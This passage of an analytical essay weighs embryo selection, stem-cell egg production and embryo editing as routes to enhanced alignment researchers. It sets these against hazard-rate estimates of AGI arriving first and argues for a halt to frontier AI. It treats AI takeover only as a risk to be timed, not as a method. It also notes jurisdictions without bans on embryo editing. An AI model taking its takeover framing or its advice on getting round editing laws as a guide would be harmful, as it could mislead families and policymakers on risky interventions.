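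However, avoiding a low IQ differs from seeking a high one, and answering a survey is much easier than going through IVF. In an earlier survey of 6,823 Americans, described in the review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, respondents imagined that they were already having IVF and that selection was free and safe. Of these, 38% said they would be more likely than not to select for educational attainment. In another survey, at least 72% approved of selecting for health, but only 30–36% approved of selecting for traits.

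If 38% of today's IVF parents selected for intelligence, uptake would be about 0.8% of American births. That is three times the lowest uptake in Shulman and Bostrom's table, but well short of their 10% scenario. Even if every couple using IVF selected for intelligence, IVF would have to become at least five times as common to reach 10%.

### Where the stronger methods stand

A targeted plan doesn't need popular support, but it requires a gain in intelligence of several standard deviations, which no clinic can provide. Iterated embryo selection and large-scale editing both depend on steps that nobody has yet carried out in people.

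Growing eggs from stem cells would be the most useful step. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* describes this as a way to give parents many more embryos to choose from. It would also spare women the hormones and egg collection, which might increase uptake more than a better genetic score would. According to *How to Make Superbabies*, about half a dozen startups were working on this in early 2025, and one of them, Conception, had raised $38 million. GeneSmith thought that about $50 million for another startup, Ovelle, would speed up progress by about a year.

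Later in 2025, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University made egg-like cells by moving the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs. About 9% of those they fertilized developed for five or six days, and all had abnormal chromosomes. The method also uses up a donated egg for each cell it makes, so it could not supply the large batches of eggs that iterated selection needs.

Another route is to edit stem cells and turn them into an embryo. The biologist Sergiy Velychko improved a protein that researchers use to make stem cells, and in his best cell line, 90% of the resulting mouse embryos led to live births. GeneSmith reported in early 2025 that Velychko needed $4 million to try the method in monkeys and had not found a funder. At that time, the record for edits in stem cells was about ten, while GeneSmith and kman's plan for a 50-point gain required 500.

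Direct editing of embryos is closer to use, but on a tiny scale. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui produced the first three gene-edited children, who became known from 2018 onwards. In June 2026, a Columbia University team edited human embryos using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA and damaged chromosomes far less than older methods. D'Agostino reports that Dieter Egli, who led the work, doesn't consider it ready for reproduction. Changing two sites might prevent a disease but would hardly affect intelligence.

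Laws against embryo editing would be less of an obstacle to enhancing a small cohort than a whole population. Each year, the U.S. Congress renews a clause that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to edit embryos for pregnancy. But GeneSmith counted more than a dozen countries with no law against it, and five others, including Italy and Panama, that allow it in certain circumstances, mostly to prevent disease. A hundred families could travel to a country that permits it, but millions would need it to be legal and affordable at home.

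### Adding up the delays

Each plan has to wait for research and then for the children to grow up, and a population-wide plan must also wait for many people to adopt it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom added up these delays and expected no significant effect before the middle of the century. Researchers have still not grown a human egg fit for reproduction from stem cells, so the same calculation now gives a later date.

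Suppose a strong method is ten years away. If a small cohort used it immediately, the children would be 25 in about 35 years, or around 2061. If the method took another 20 years to become common, there would not be many enhanced adults until around 2081. Twenty years is optimistic, given how slowly IVF has spread, although cheap eggs from stem cells and the promise of healthier children might attract many more parents. The *FAQ* points out that the same technology would serve both disease prevention and intelligence, so families with no interest in IQ could help pay for it.

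More money could shorten the research, and good marketing could speed uptake, but neither can do much to shorten childhood. Benson-Tilsen allows at least 15 or 20 years before enhanced children can help, a little less than the 20 to 25 years assumed here. Some might start early; Terence Tao, for example, had a doctorate by 21. But a young researcher would still have to learn the field, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the work itself might take decades.

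Waiting to see whether the first strongly enhanced children developed safely would add at least ten more years. A targeted plan could skip this wait if it accepted the risk of having its whole cohort at once.

### Whether there is enough time

Benson-Tilsen concedes in the *FAQ* that enhancement at conception is almost totally useless if AGI comes within 15 years. To show why it might still be worth pursuing, he uses a hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in any given year if it hasn't already. The table applies several rates to the delays above, with each rate held constant over time.

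| Plan | Years until the first adults | No AGI yet, at 2% a year | At 5% a year | At 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's embryo selection | 25 | 60% | 28% | 7% |
| Small cohort, strong method | 35 | 49% | 17% | 2.5% |
| Wide uptake, strong method | 55 | 33% | 6% | 0.3% |

GeneSmith's estimates from early 2025 fit the row for a small cohort. GeneSmith put the chance that AI takes over first at over 50%, which is close to that row's value in the 2% column. GeneSmith also estimated that gene editing matters in 10–20% of futures, which is close to the value in the 5% column.

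Benson-Tilsen replies that even a late solution can be valuable. If the hazard rate is 5% a year, finding a lasting way out of the danger in 40 years instead of 50 would lower the risk of extinction by about 5 percentage points, because that is the chance of AGI arriving between those dates. At 10% a year, the reduction would be about one point. Few projects could do as much, and he argues that one more person can contribute more to a neglected field than to AI safety, which already employs thousands.

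The calculation is correct, but it assumes that enhancement will provide a way out. If it has only a 10% chance of doing so, the 5 points shrink to half a point. The calculation also assumes that the danger is the same every year. If the chance of AGI were 20% a year for the next ten years and 5% a year after that, saving ten years would be worth just under one point even if enhancement were certain to work.

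He also doubts that AGI is near. He thinks today's AI systems got most of their abilities by learning from human examples and remain much worse than people at forming new concepts and learning from little data. He does not expect AI help with coding to speed up the most important research much, because coding was not holding that research back.

Progress in 2026 has weakened this reply. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. They could not have copied the mathematical solutions from human examples, although they might have built them from known techniques. If AI can contribute original ideas to mathematics, it may also be able to contribute the ideas still needed to build AGI. The higher hazard rates in the table now look more plausible than when GeneSmith estimated them.

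These results do not prove that AI could replace enhanced alignment researchers, because there is no way to check the safety of a superintelligence as a computer checks a mathematical proof, line by line.

Benson-Tilsen suggests that, before any enhanced children grow up, even a credible plan for enhancement could weaken the case for AGI as a route to abundance, though presumably not by much. Enhancing adults could also help sooner if it worked, but he expects that to take decades too without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

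### Why both plans need a halt

If AGI is likely within a decade or two, neither plan has much chance of helping unless someone delays it. A halt to frontier AI development would improve the odds more than any advance in genetics. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a small cohort has a 2.5% chance of growing up before it arrives. If a halt cut the yearly chance to 1%, the cohort's chance would rise to about 70%, and the chance of wide uptake of a strong method before AGI would rise from 0.3% to about 58%.

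No such halt is in force. A bill in the US Congress would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law as of December 2026. A ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue unless their governments joined it.

The halt would then have to last 35 years. The United States will hold about nine presidential elections in that time, and any of the winners might decide that waiting is too dangerous. An international ban can stay in force for longer than that without every country obeying it. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme in violation of it until the early 1990s. AI research that needs only ordinary computers would be even easier to hide.

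Benson-Tilsen argues that if there is only one lasting way out of the danger, reaching it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the halt by a year. This favours enhancing a small cohort when a halt seems fragile. With the delays assumed here, a 40-year halt would give the first strongly enhanced adults about five years to work, but a widely enhanced generation would not reach the same age until 15 years after the halt ended.
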